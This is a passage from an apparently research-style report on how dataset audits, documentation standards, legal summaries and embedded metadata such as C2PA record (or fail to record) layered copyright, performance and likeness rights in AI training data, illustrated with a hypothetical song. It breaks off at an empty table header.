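An audit that examines a dataset's sources can catch a case like Books3. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built software at LG AI Research for this kind of audit. It starts from a dataset's web page, finds the licence terms, and lists the datasets, websites, AI models and tools used to make the dataset. It then repeats the process for each of those until it finds no more. The longest chain it traced had 16 levels.

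The software scores the dataset and each source from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on 14 criteria, such as whether a licence exists, whether it allows changes and whether the data includes personal information. A dataset's own score is the weighted sum of its marks. Its aggregate score uses the worst mark on each criterion across the dataset and everything behind it:

Aggregate score = Σ (weight of criterion × lowest mark on that criterion among the dataset and its sources)

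UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, has an MIT licence and looks commercially usable when considered alone. But its history includes Common Crawl and OpenAI's GPT-4, so its aggregate score puts it in the riskiest of seven classes.

The team tested the software on 216 datasets against answers that five legal experts had agreed on. It scored 81% for finding sources, with points deducted for both missed and wrongly added sources, while lawyers working individually scored 64%. It took under a minute per dataset, compared with about 40 minutes for a lawyer. The aggregate score uses the worst mark, so missing a source can make a dataset look safer than it is, but never riskier.

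Kim and colleagues ran the software on 3,612 datasets, including the 3,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Of the 2,852 whose own licence allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still looked commercially usable after the software checked their sources. The software also examined 25,266 direct links between a dataset or other product and something used to make it. In 8,268, the source did not permit redistribution, and in another 1,637 the product did not follow the source's share-alike terms.

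The 21% measures risk and does not mean that using the other 79% is unlawful. A single web crawl anywhere in a dataset's history can put it in the worst class, even though fair use or the European text and data mining exception may excuse the copying. Terms that forbid using a model's output to build competitors also count against a dataset, but these are contract terms, and Mahari and colleagues note that it is disputed whether they bind someone who merely downloads the dataset. A cautious company might still want such a strict test, since it shows how many questions the dataset's own licence leaves open.

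The Data Provenance Initiative found a similar gap when it extended its work beyond text. Its 2024 audit, by Longpre and colleagues, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions.

Both audits trace a dataset's sources, which brings them closer to measuring partial labels than checking only the dataset's own licence would. A compiler may have correctly applied a permissive licence to their own contribution, while tracing the sources shows that other terms apply to the rest. But both audits still record a single set of terms for each source. If a dataset contains recordings from YouTube, they trace the recordings to YouTube but don't separate the record label's rights from the songwriters'.

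Likeness gets slightly more attention. Kim and colleagues' method includes checks for personal information and for the consent of the people concerned. They left the consent check out of their published analysis because it is mainly for use inside companies.

### Audio datasets

Layered rights matter most in audio datasets. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 149 papers on audio models from May 2023 to May 2024 and identified 175 datasets. Two researchers independently assessed each dataset and judged that a third of the music datasets, 35% of those with other sounds and 20% of the speech datasets had the potential to infringe copyright. The introduction to the 2024 preprint gives an overall share of 35%, but the results by type give 27%, which the preprint also reports later.

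The researchers made one yes-or-no judgement per dataset, based mostly on its source. They counted anything scraped from YouTube as potentially infringing. They counted two music datasets, from the Free Music Archive and Jamendo, as safe because they took the music on those websites to be in the public domain.

The version Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) published a year later contradicts that judgement. They examined nine prominent datasets more closely and found that the music from both websites has a variety of licences, many of which forbid commercial use or adaptations. Only three of the nine datasets had permissive licences throughout. The survey's percentages therefore show roughly where the audio came from but little about what a developer may do with it.

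One of the nine, the Lakh MIDI Dataset, shows why even a detailed list of licences can mislead. MIDI files store the notes of a song as instructions and contain no recorded sound, so the main copyright in them is in the compositions. According to Agnew and colleagues, Lakh's licence comes from The Echo Nest, a defunct music analytics company whose data was the basis for an earlier dataset. A researcher who obeys the licence's ban on commercial use may still need the songwriters' permission, which an analytics company would not normally have been able to give.

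The speech dataset VCTK raises a similar question. It contains recordings of people reading sentences from a Scottish newspaper and has a permissive licence. Whether that licence is enough depends on what the newspaper and the people recorded agreed to, and a single answer for the dataset cannot record either agreement. *Sound Check* addresses voices, but as a privacy problem. The nine datasets contain the voiceprints of tens of thousands of people, often with information that reveals their names.

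Outsiders have no dataset to audit for many commercial music generators. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that developers still disclose little about training data, although some document their sources. It adds that a licensing agreement between companies does not show where all the training data came from, settle other parties' claims or prove that musicians consented.

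### Correct labels that cover only some of the rights

The table shows what the audits recorded besides the licence on each dataset.

| Audit | Sample | Unit that received a licence record | Other information about rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues | 1,858 text datasets | Dataset | Original source of the text |
| Agnew and colleagues | 175 audio datasets, nine in detail | Dataset | Licences of the source material for the nine; voiceprints as a privacy risk |
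| Kim and colleagues | 3,612 datasets and their sources | Dataset or source | Whether there is personal information |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* | 1,015 permissively labelled datasets, with models and applications | Dataset, model or application | Copyright notices that name a rights holder |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* | 232,270 chains | Dataset, model or application | Several licence categories for one dataset, if declared |

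None of these audits has separate entries for composition, recording, performance and likeness rights. A dataset whose licence label is accurate but covers only one of these would pass the checks for missing and wrong labels, so the audits do not show how common such datasets are. The evidence for such partial labels comes from individual datasets.

The best-documented case is AudioSet, a widely used collection of labels for the sounds in about two million ten-second YouTube clips. *Sound Effects Dataset Unification With the Universal Category System* (2026) lists a Creative Commons attribution licence for the labels and a Creative Commons share-alike licence for the system of categories. Neither covers the audio. AudioSet provides video identifiers and times instead of the audio, and each video has its own copyright.

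Other researchers leave out this distinction. *SAO-Instruct* (2025), a paper on editing audio with written instructions, describes AudioSet in its licence appendix simply as available under the attribution licence. That is true of the clip descriptions, but a reader could easily think it also covers the sound, even though the paper says in the same appendix that clips from the audio-sharing website Freesound have individual licences.

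*Sound Effects Dataset Unification* advises anyone combining datasets to follow the most restrictive terms among them. This rule works when licences cover every right and differ only in strictness. It does not replace a missing permission, such as a songwriter's consent to the use of a tune in a YouTube clip.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a model developer. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stability AI prepared a dataset of openly licensed audio from Freesound and the Free Music Archive. Software first picked out Freesound recordings that seemed to contain at least 30 seconds of music, and a content-detection company then checked these for copyrighted songs. Most of the recordings the team removed were field recordings with copyrighted music playing in the background. Someone who records a street scene can license their own recording,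 and Freesound can display that licence correctly, but the licence does not cover a song playing in a nearby shop.

Evans and colleagues kept 472,618 Freesound recordings but did not publish how many they removed. That number would have given a first estimate of how often a correctly licensed recording contains a work the licence does not cover. The estimate would probably have been too low, because the check would have missed a recording with only ten seconds of a song, and under the *Pelham* ruling a much shorter extract can infringe a record producer's rights in the EU. For the Free Music Archive, the team compared track information with a database of copyrighted music, and people reviewed the possible matches. That method can catch a famous song uploaded under its own title, but it would probably miss an uncredited sample inside another track.

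## Can dataset documentation record several rights in one item?

Evans and colleagues had to search Freesound recordings for copyrighted songs because each recording came with one licence and no list of other people's work in it. Dataset documentation, the description that compilers publish with their data, could include such a list, but whether it does depends largely on the form the compiler fills in.

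One way to compare the forms is to enter "Tin Harbour" in each. Suppose a compiler uploads a dataset of 10,000 songs to Hugging Face, under a contract in which the record label allows AI training on its recordings. "Tin Harbour" is one of the songs, and the compiler knows about all eight of its rights:

- **Entries 1 and 2:** the two writers' shares of the composition
- **Entry 3:** the recording
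- **Entries 4 and 5:** the 1969 recording sampled in the chorus, and the composition on it
- **Entries 6 and 7:** the performances of the singer and the session guitarist
- **Entry 8:** the singer's voice

Nobody has asked the writers, the owners of the sample or the singer about AI training. The compiler answers each form truthfully but gives only the information it requires. How many of the eight entries can a developer still find?

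### Questionnaires for people to read

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and published the final version in 2021. It is a list of several dozen questions, modelled on the datasheets for electronic components, and compilers answer them in prose. One question covers the licence or terms of use for the dataset itself. Another is whether any third parties have "imposed IP-based or other restrictions on the data associated with the instances", where an instance is a single item. Compilers who answer yes should describe the restrictions and reproduce the licence terms. Other questions cover whether people can be identified from the data and whether they consented.

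The third-party question is the best prompt for layered rights in any of the older forms, but it covers only restrictions that third parties have "imposed" on the data. The writers of "Tin Harbour" have never heard of the dataset, so a compiler could honestly answer no, although copyright restricts the copying whether or not the writers act. A more careful compiler would mention compositions and samples, but in a single answer for all 10,000 songs. The developer would learn that some songs contain samples, but not which songs or whose samples they use.

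Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because they hoped the questions would make the people compiling a dataset think about their choices. That is a good reason to write datasheets in prose, but a developer cannot search a thousand prose datasheets for songs with an unlicensed composition.

Google's Data Cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson described in 2022, also rely mostly on prose. They arrange information in three levels, from a quick overview to technical specifics, so that readers can choose how much to read. The template covers the dataset's publishers, sources and access rules, as well as sensitive information about people, which could include the singer's voice. A compiler could add a section on music rights, but the next compiler might organise it differently or leave it out.

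### Licence fields for software to read

A Hugging Face dataset card starts with metadata that the website uses for its search filters. The licence field takes a value from a fixed list, or "other" with a name and a link. Compilers can enter several licences but cannot use the field to show which right each one covers. The label's contract is not a standard public licence, so the compiler would choose "other" and link to the label's terms. The field would then record only entry 3, as a link that applies to all 10,000 songs. The rest of the card has room for notes on sources and personal information, but a developer who filters by licence won't see them.

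Croissant is a format for machine-readable dataset descriptions, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. The paper that introduced it, *Croissant* (2024), describes it as a layer of metadata on top of the data, which can stay in its existing format. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata. The number of compilers who wrote this metadata themselves may be lower, because large repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle embed it in their dataset pages. A repository can derive the metadata from an existing dataset card, so a wrong licence on the card can be copied into Croissant.

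MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every description to state a licence for the dataset. Compilers can list several, but the field has the same weakness as Hugging Face's. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, also provides two more precise tools:

- **Usage information** can attach conditions to the whole dataset or to part of it.
- **Annotations** can attach information to a single record or value. In one of MLCommons' examples, an annotation links each image label to the person who wrote it, with their age and gender.

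A compiler could use annotations to link each song to its rights holders, which would preserve all eight entries. But the specification has no standard field for the kind of right, so each compiler would have to invent one. If the compiler of the song dataset fills in only the required fields, a developer sees the label's terms but not the other seven entries.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard for listing software components and their licences, has had a profile for datasets since version 3.0 in 2024. It distinguishes the **declared licence**, which comes with the data, from the **concluded licence**, which whoever writes the SPDX record believes applies. For Books3, the collection of pirated books with an MIT label, an auditor could record MIT as declared and then conclude that no licence covers the books. None of the other forms has a standard place to record such a disagreement.

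SPDX records can also describe single files and "snippets", which are parts of a file with their own licence. Programmers use snippets for code copied from elsewhere, and snippets are the closest thing in any of these forms to a nested work. The compiler could mark the part of "Tin Harbour" that contains the 1969 sample, but that part would also contain the new singing and guitar, since the producer mixed them with the sample.

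Layers are harder to record in SPDX. The standard lets authors join licences with "AND", meaning a developer must comply with both, but this doesn't show which licence covers the composition and which covers the recording. If the label has licensed the recording and nobody has licensed the composition, it is safest to treat the whole file as lacking a sufficient licence. That warns the developer but doesn't record that the label has agreed.

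### Provenance standards written by companies

The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, developed its Data Provenance Standards to give companies a common way to describe the datasets they buy and share. The eight standards include ones for a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections and intended use. The metadata labels whole datasets, and the legal rights tag can show whether a dataset has any copyright-protected material, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. CMSWire reports that the tag also covers required attributions and any associated copyright or trademark. Version 1.0.0 has a place for the consent wording people see when a company collects their personal data, according to CMS Critic.

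For the song dataset, the legal rights tag would record only that copyright material is present, without distinguishing the compositions, the recording and the sample. The consent wording might help with the singer's voice, but only if somebody had asked the singer to consent to this use. A recording contract from 2019 is unlikely to contain such consent.

OASIS, an organisation that develops technical standards, has taken over the work. Its *Call for Participation* announced metadata "down to database, table, and column levels". *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the committee's draft, dated 7 May 2026, to comments until 12 June. Column-level records would help if a dataset had lyrics in one column and audio in another, because each column could have its own terms. They would not separate the eight entries in "Tin Harbour", which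 are all in one audio file and therefore in one cell.

### Summaries required by law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers sources including public datasets, licensed data, web scraping and data from the provider's own users. Providers must also describe how they respect opt-outs from text and data mining. The template has no separate section on personal data.

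In the template, providers describe their data mainly by source. They name a public dataset individually only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used in that medium. A set of 10,000 four-minute songs has about 670 hours of audio. If a provider used 100,000 hours of public audio, the set would be about 0.7% of it and would appear only as part of a general description. For scraped content, providers list the web domains that supplied the most data, normally the top 10%. If the provider had taken "Tin Harbour" from YouTube, the summary would list YouTube, and the songwriters would learn very little from it.

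Providers give even less detail about licensed data. They state whether they have commercial licences from rights holders or their representatives, and for which media. A provider with a licence from one record label would truthfully answer yes for audio. Songwriters would not learn from the summary that the licence left out their compositions.

California's AB 2013 has required similar disclosures since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, which the law defines as AI that can generate synthetic content emulating its training data, as the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) explains. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including their sources or owners. Three of the required disclosures bear on the song:

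- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether the datasets include personal information

For "Tin Harbour", the copyright answer is yes, but that single answer covers everything from the composition to the sample. The licensing answer can mislead in the same way as the European one, because a licence from the label alone justifies a yes. The privacy answer is less certain. California's privacy law treats biometric information as personal but excludes much information that is already public, and a released song is public.

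Enforcement has had little time to develop. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so prosecutors or private claimants would probably have to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

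In an early challenge to AB 2013, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, in part because xAI had not identified its supposed secrets specifically enough.

### The song in each form

The table shows what information about "Tin Harbour" each form keeps. A merged entry means the form records a fact about a group of rights without separating them or naming their holders.

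| Form | Level of record | One value or many | Whose word the reader relies on | What remains of the eight entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Dataset | Prose answers | Compiler | 3; perhaps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 as general remarks |
| Data Cards | Dataset | Prose answers | Compiler | 8 as a general remark; others only if the compiler adds them |
| Hugging Face licence tag | Dataset | One or several licences | Uploader | 3 |
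| Croissant 1.1, required fields only | Dataset | One or several licences | Compiler, or the card that a repository converted | 3 |
| Croissant 1.1 with custom annotations | Item | Many | Compiler | All eight, under field names the compiler invented |
| SPDX 3 | Dataset, file or part of a file | Declared and concluded licences, which can combine several | Supplier for the declared licence; author of the record for the concluded one | 3 and 4 separately; other licences without the right they cover |
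| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Dataset | One set of tags | Supplier of the data | 1 to 5 merged; 8 as personal data |
| EU template | Source: dataset, type of source or web domain | Lists, short descriptions and yes-or-no answers | Model provider | None |
| AB 2013 | Datasets, in summary | Short descriptions and yes-or-no answers | Developer | 1 to 5 merged; perhaps 8 as personal information |

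The performances (entries 6 and 7) are the hardest to record. A guitarist's right in a performance is neither a licence on the dataset nor sensitive personal data, and in Europe it isn't strictly a copyright either, so only a custom record has an obvious place for it.

The legal summaries record layered rights poorly, partly because they are meant to give the public and rights holders only a rough understanding of what went into a model. The recitals of the AI Act describe the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A summary can help a songwriter decide whether to ask questions, but it lacks the detail a developer needs to check that rights have been cleared.

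### One record for each right

Croissant could hold a proper rights record because it uses linked data, a way of writing metadata in which entries can point to one another and borrow terms from other standards. MLCommons recommends describing usage conditions with ODRL, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C. An ODRL permission is the right to perform an action on an asset, and it is valid only if the user meets its constraints and duties.

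The simplified sample below records the composition of "Tin Harbour" after the first writer has licensed it for training in the United States and Germany but the second has not agreed. Terms prefixed `sc` come from schema.org, a general vocabulary for web pages; `odrl` terms come from ODRL; `prov` terms come from W3C's provenance vocabulary; and `ex` terms are invented for this example.

```json
{
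  "@id": "tin-harbour.mp3",
  "@type": "sc:MusicRecording",
  "ex:rights": [
    {
      "ex:kindOfRight": "composition",
      "ex:share": "60%",
      "sc:copyrightHolder": "First writer",
      "sc:usageInfo": {
        "@type": "odrl:Agreement",
        "odrl:assigner": "First writer",
        "odrl:assignee": "Developer",
        "odrl:permission": {
          "odrl:target": "composition-of-tin-harbour",
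          "odrl:action": "ex:trainModel",
          "odrl:constraint": {
            "odrl:leftOperand": "odrl:spatial",
            "odrl:operator": "odrl:isAnyOf",
            "odrl:rightOperand": ["US", "DE"]
          }
        }
      },
      "prov:wasDerivedFrom": "first-writer-licence.pdf"
    },
    {
      "ex:kindOfRight": "composition",
      "ex:share": "40%",
      "sc:copyrightHolder": "Second writer",
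      "ex:status": "no permission found",
      "prov:wasDerivedFrom": "songwriter-agreement-2019.pdf"
    }
  ]
}
```

Existing standards supply more than half of the terms needed to record several rights in one item. They have terms for the rights holder, the person granting permission, the person receiving it, the territory and the document that supports the record. Schema.org also distinguishes a musical composition from a recording of it and can link the two.

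The `ex` terms stand in for terms these vocabularies lack. None has an agreed term for the kind of right that covers performances and voices as well as copyright. ODRL's general vocabulary includes actions such as reproducing and translating, but not training a model. ODRL also has no natural way to express that nobody has found a permission, because a policy must contain at least one permission, prohibition or duty, and the second writer has given none of these.

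Software would also need rules for combining the records. In the United States, the first writer's non-exclusive licence would normally be enough for the composition, whereas in Germany both writers must consent. The sample records who agreed to what, but a program cannot determine from it that the same file still needs one more permission in Germany. Someone has to write these rules separately and update them when the law changes.

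A compiler could avoid writing out a block like this for each of the 10,000 songs by keeping one table of songs, one of rights and one of contracts. The label's contract would appear once, and thousands of rights records could point to it. Croissant can describe tables that refer to one another, and MLCommons' specification includes an example that joins film ratings to film titles through a shared identifier.

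### Two datasets with a licence for each part

Two dataset papers from 2026 list a licence for each component. Neither separates the rights within an item, but they show that compilers can document licences component by component with modest effort.

In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents into a collection of 923,158 records. They put an MIT licence on their own code and tables and stated that it does not replace anyone else's terms. A separate table gives each benchmark's source and the licence or access conditions they found. Some rows list parts of a benchmark separately. For MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the code is under an MIT licence and the competition data is under the Kaggle website's terms.

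The team also recorded that, for at least eight of the 30 benchmarks, it found no explicit licence for the release it used. Where a source restricted access or had unclear terms, the team left out the test questions and published, at most, identifiers and results. It did the same for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions. That dataset has an MIT tag on Hugging Face, so a program that read only the tag would have treated the questions as free to copy, but its publishers ask users not to share or upload it again.

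Zhao, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Anything*, built Attention-1.75M, a collection of data on where people look in images and videos. Their licence table has 16 rows: five datasets with a Creative Commons attribution licence, two with an MIT licence and nine for research only. They restricted the whole collection to research use to comply with the datasets that have the strictest terms.

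Their table also shows how a licence for each component can still miss rights. Hollywood-2, a set of 1,707 film clips with eye-tracking data, is listed under an attribution licence. The researchers can license their eye-tracking measurements, but a film clip also involves the studio's copyright, the actors' performances and faces, and often a song. The table does not show whether any of those rights holders agreed. ETMD, also in the collection, uses clips from Oscar-winning films and is listed as research only. Both datasets contain commercial films, so the licences probably differ because of what each set of researchers wrote, not what the studios allowed.

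The licence table also omits MIT1003 and AVAD, which appear in the paper's lists of datasets, and has a row for MIT300, which is missing from those lists. This may be a simple slip, but it would matter to someone relying on the table.

### Cost

Critics can fairly object that nobody could record several rights per item for billions of items. If each of the 5.85 billion pictures listed in LAION-5B needed only three records, for the photographer, the person shown and an artwork in the background, the dataset would need about 17.5 billion records. At one minute per record, the research would take about 146,000 years of full-time work.

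The two 2026 papers offer a partial answer, because their tables needed only 30 and 16 rows. One row can cover many items that share a source and terms. This would work for music licensed from a label or pictures from an agency, but it works poorly for a web crawl, where millions of sites have different owners and many pages contain other people's work.

Software can reduce the work of reading public licences, as Kim and colleagues showed with their tool for tracing a dataset's sources. But it has no access to private contracts, such as one between a guitarist and a label. Dataset compilers could start with commercial music and films, because these have many owners who are willing to sue and the best paperwork.

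A complete rights record is not realistic for the open web at present. A compiler could still mark the rights as unknown, which takes almost no effort and is more accurate than applying a permissive licence to the whole corpus.

### Trade secrets

Developers also argue that detailed records would help their competitors. This objection has some force against publishing the records. A list of every song in a training dataset would reveal which data a company thought worth having, and a table of contracts might reveal what it paid. Publication would also help rights holders identify whom to sue, and some developers may worry about that more than about competition.

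A developer can keep a record for each right without publishing it. The record labels examined Suno's training data through discovery, so Suno did not have to make it public. An auditor could work under a similar duty of confidentiality. The public version of the record could list the kinds of right cleared for each source and leave out prices and song titles. The contents of datasets that anyone can download, such as the two from 2026, are already public.

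The objection is therefore a better argument against detailed public summaries than against detailed records. The AI Act and AB 2013 both accept summaries, and developers could still keep better records for their own use.

### Unreliable entries

A more detailed form can also lead to more specific mistakes. MLCommons' own specification, for example, describes a sample policy as allowing general research use for non-commercial purposes, but the code below permits health, medical or biomedical use instead. A program following the code would apply a narrower permission than the text describes, and nothing in the file would flag the mismatch.

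IBM ran into similar problems when it tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards, which it helped write with 18 other companies. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that public provenance information can be incorrect or missing, so staff have to follow up by hand. IBM says its data reviews became faster during the test, but it gives no figures and acknowledges that other improvements contributed.

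One of IBM's recommendations would also suit records of rights. The draft standards required compilers to state whether their data was anonymised. IBM found this hard to answer accurately because legal definitions of anonymisation vary, and suggested that compilers name the privacy tool they had used instead. Whether a song is cleared is hard to answer for the same reason. A compiler can more reliably record who signed a contract, when, and for which uses, and leave the legal conclusion to someone qualified.

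SPDX's two licence fields allow the same division of work because they keep the supplier's claim next to the reviewer's conclusion. Krsteski and colleagues did this informally when they noted the MIT tag on *Humanity's Last Exam* and then followed the publishers' request. A link to the evidence would let a later reviewer check the conclusion.

A dataset record can cite a genuine contract and still name the wrong rights holder. The compiler of the song dataset sees the label's promise that it controls the performances on "Tin Harbour". If the session guitarist never signed a transfer, the record for entry 7 will wrongly name the label as holder, with an accurate copy of the contract as evidence.

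## Can C2PA and other embedded metadata carry each right with the file?

If someone copies "Tin Harbour" from one dataset into another, the list of its eight rights stays behind in the first dataset's records. Embedded metadata, which is stored inside the file, could travel with the song. The music and photography businesses kept such records long before AI developers wanted their files, and those records already separate several of the rights.

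### Codes for songs and recordings

In music, a label gives each recording an International Standard Recording Code (ISRC). The composition has a separate International Standard Musical Work Code (ISWC), which collecting societies issue after the writers register the song. If another band covered "Tin Harbour", its version would have a new ISRC but the same ISWC. The sampled soul record dates from 1969, before ISRCs existed, so it would have its own pair of codes only if a label has since given it an ISRC.

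Neither code shows who owns which rights. The first characters of an ISRC identify whoever registered the recording, who may have sold it since. Companies exchange ownership details separately, often in data formats from DDEX, an industry consortium. Labels use one format to send releases to streaming services, publishers use another to claim shares in compositions, and studios can use a third to log who played on a session. These records can cover entries 1 to 7 if the companies fill in the relevant fields, but they have no field for the singer's voice as distinct from the performance.

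Song files carry little of this information. ID3 tags, the usual metadata in MP3 files, have standard fields for the ISRC and the composer's name but none for the ISWC. A developer who finds an ISRC has to look up the composition elsewhere, and that lookup often fails. Labels frequently release a recording before the writers have agreed on their shares, so the composition may have no ISWC when streaming starts.

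The best evidence of how often the link fails comes from the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects American streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers. When it began operating in 2021, streaming services handed over about $424 million in past royalties they had not matched to a copyright owner. The collective has since matched roughly nine-tenths of the money it handles. The share of recordings without a match is probably higher than the share of money, because obscure recordings earn little and are the hardest to trace. A training dataset can contain as many obscure recordings as famous ones, so a developer will probably match a smaller share than the collective does.

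### Fields for photographs

Photographers can store more rights information in the file. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains the main set of metadata fields for photographs. It took several licensing fields from the PLUS Coalition, a group that standardises image licences. The café picture from the earlier example could use these:

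| Field | What it would record for the café picture |
|---|---|
| Copyright owner | The photographer |
| Licensor | The agency |
| Model release status and document number | Whether the woman signed a release, and which one |
| Property release status and document number | The same for the café's owner |
| Artwork or object in the image | The mural, its painter and a copyright notice |
| Data mining | One answer for the whole picture |

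This comes closer to recording layered and nested rights than any of the standard dataset forms. But the model release field shows only that a release exists and how complete it is, so a developer would still have to read the release itself to learn whether it covers machine learning. The data mining field holds only one value, so the painter and the woman cannot add their own.

The field gives a single answer by design. In a presentation, IPTC (2023) argued that people would not use the field unless it had a small set of fixed values. The values include "allowed", a complete ban, and bans limited to AI training or to generative AI training.

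Few published pictures have kept any of these fields. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news websites, examined 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers on 1 November 2026. Only 9.9% had any IPTC metadata, and the pictures from 377 of the publishers had none. According to IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* for an earlier run, 5.2% of pictures had a copyright entry, 1.2% a link to the licensor and 0.7% a data mining preference. The survey does not track model releases, property releases or artworks. It also covers only the main picture in each article, which is the most likely to have come from an agency with its metadata intact, so the rates for all pictures on these websites are probably lower.

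### How C2PA works

Anyone can edit an IPTC field without leaving a trace. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that makes such changes detectable by storing a signed history with the file. The public name for this history is Content Credentials, and the technical name is a manifest. Software creates one in four steps:

1. A camera, audio editor or other program writes a series of **assertions**, which are statements about the file, such as which program made it and what edits someone applied.
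2. If the file contains other files, the program lists each of them as an **ingredient**. When an ingredient has its own manifest, the program copies that in too.
3. The program calculates a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the data it covers. This **hard binding** ties the manifest to one exact version of the file.
4. The program lists the assertions and their hashes in a **claim**, then signs the claim with a private key.

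Anyone who receives the file can run software that recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates. If everything matches, the recipient knows which certificate holder signed the statements and that nobody has changed them or the protected content since. The recipient does not learn whether the statements are true because, under its own principles, C2PA checks only that they belong to the file, have the correct form and have not been tampered with.

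Since version 2.0, from January 2024, C2PA's trusted certificates have been for hardware and software, so the signature typically identifies the maker of the camera or editing program and reveals less about people. The specification separates "created" assertions, for which the signer is responsible, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere and include anything a person typed in. A statement that a label owns "Tin Harbour" would normally be gathered, because audio editing software cannot verify who owns a song. The signature protects the statement from alteration, but the signer does not vouch for it.

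*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media (2026)*, a critique of the specifications, concludes that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses, including legal evidence. An auditor can use a manifest to identify whom to ask about a file, but would still need the contracts to establish chain of title.

### Stating a preference about training

Early versions of C2PA included an assertion about training and data mining, which version 2.0 removed. Rosenthol (2024), who works on the standard at Adobe, explained that it had moved unchanged to a new group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership. That group is the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation.

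The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) lets a person state whether others may use a file for data mining, AI training, generative AI training or inference (use as input to a finished model). The person can mark each use as "allowed", "not allowed" or "constrained", and can explain any constraint. A songwriter could therefore let a file be used to train a music-recognition system but not a music generator. The assertion has no field for the kind of right the person holds.

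Moving the assertion has left several ways to state the same preference. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that publishes C2PA software, once told developers to use C2PA's own assertion instead of the PLUS data mining field. It now directs them to CAWG's version. A careful scraper has to read all three, because an old picture could have a PLUS field, an early C2PA assertion and a CAWG assertion, which may not agree.

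So far, an audit would rarely find the newest kind of embedded rights metadata, the CAWG training and data mining assertion. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reports a search for it on the websites of 502 publishers. Only one publisher, IPTC itself, used it, on four images.

The other main contribution of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) is its *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets someone prove control of a digital identity and document their role in the file's history. That person signs chosen assertions, separately from the software maker's signature on the whole manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* explains that organisations can sign with a certificate, while individuals can use an intermediary that collects and verifies evidence of who they are.

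An identity signature is only as reliable as whoever issued the identity. The Content Authenticity Initiative warns in *Using the CAWG identity assertion* that anyone can create some kinds of digital identifier, so its software distrusts issuers that are not on an approved list. Even a verified identity does not establish ownership. The session guitarist could prove who they are and that they played on "Tin Harbour" without showing whether they had transferred their rights to the label.

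### A manifest for "Tin Harbour"

Suppose the label reopens the 2019 studio session in software that supports C2PA and exports the song again. The session still has the soul sample, the vocal take and the guitar take as separate audio files, so the software can list each as an ingredient. This is an advantage over documenting the finished MP3, in which the sounds are mixed together.

The simplified manifest below lists the sample, the record label's permission for training, and the second writer's refusal. The `signer` and `signs` fields abbreviate the identity assertion, and the example omits the hashes, signatures and other ingredients. C2PA lets anyone define an assertion under their own domain name, and `com.example.rights` is one invented for this example.

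```json
{
  "created_assertions": {
    "c2pa.actions.v2": {
      "actions": [
        { "action": "c2pa.created" },
        { "action": "c2pa.placed", "ingredient": "c2pa.ingredient.v3" }
      ]
    },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3": {
      "dc:title": "1969 soul record",
      "relationship": "componentOf"
    }
  },
  "gathered_assertions": {
    "cawg.training-mining": {
      "cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "allowed" }
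    },
    "cawg.training-mining__1": {
      "cawg.ai_generative_training": { "use": "notAllowed" }
    },
    "cawg.identity": {
      "signer": "Record label",
      "signs": "cawg.training-mining"
    },
    "cawg.identity__1": {
      "signer": "Second writer",
      "signs": "cawg.training-mining__1"
    },
    "com.example.rights": {
      "cawg.training-mining": "recording",
      "cawg.training-mining__1": "composition, 40% share"
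    }
  }
}
```

The label `componentOf` means the soul record is part of the new song. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which follows version 2.4 of the specification, describes two other relationships. `parentOf` marks an earlier version of the same file, and `inputTo` marks something that a process such as an AI model used.

C2PA can also mark a time range in a recording, such as seconds 68 to 72. This would locate the four-second sample but, like an SPDX snippet, would not separate it from the new singing and guitar. C2PA also suggests identifying a single track, which works only if the exported file still has separate tracks.

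The table shows where each right could go.

| Entry | Existing trade record | Place in the manifest | Who could sign for it |
|---|---|---|---|
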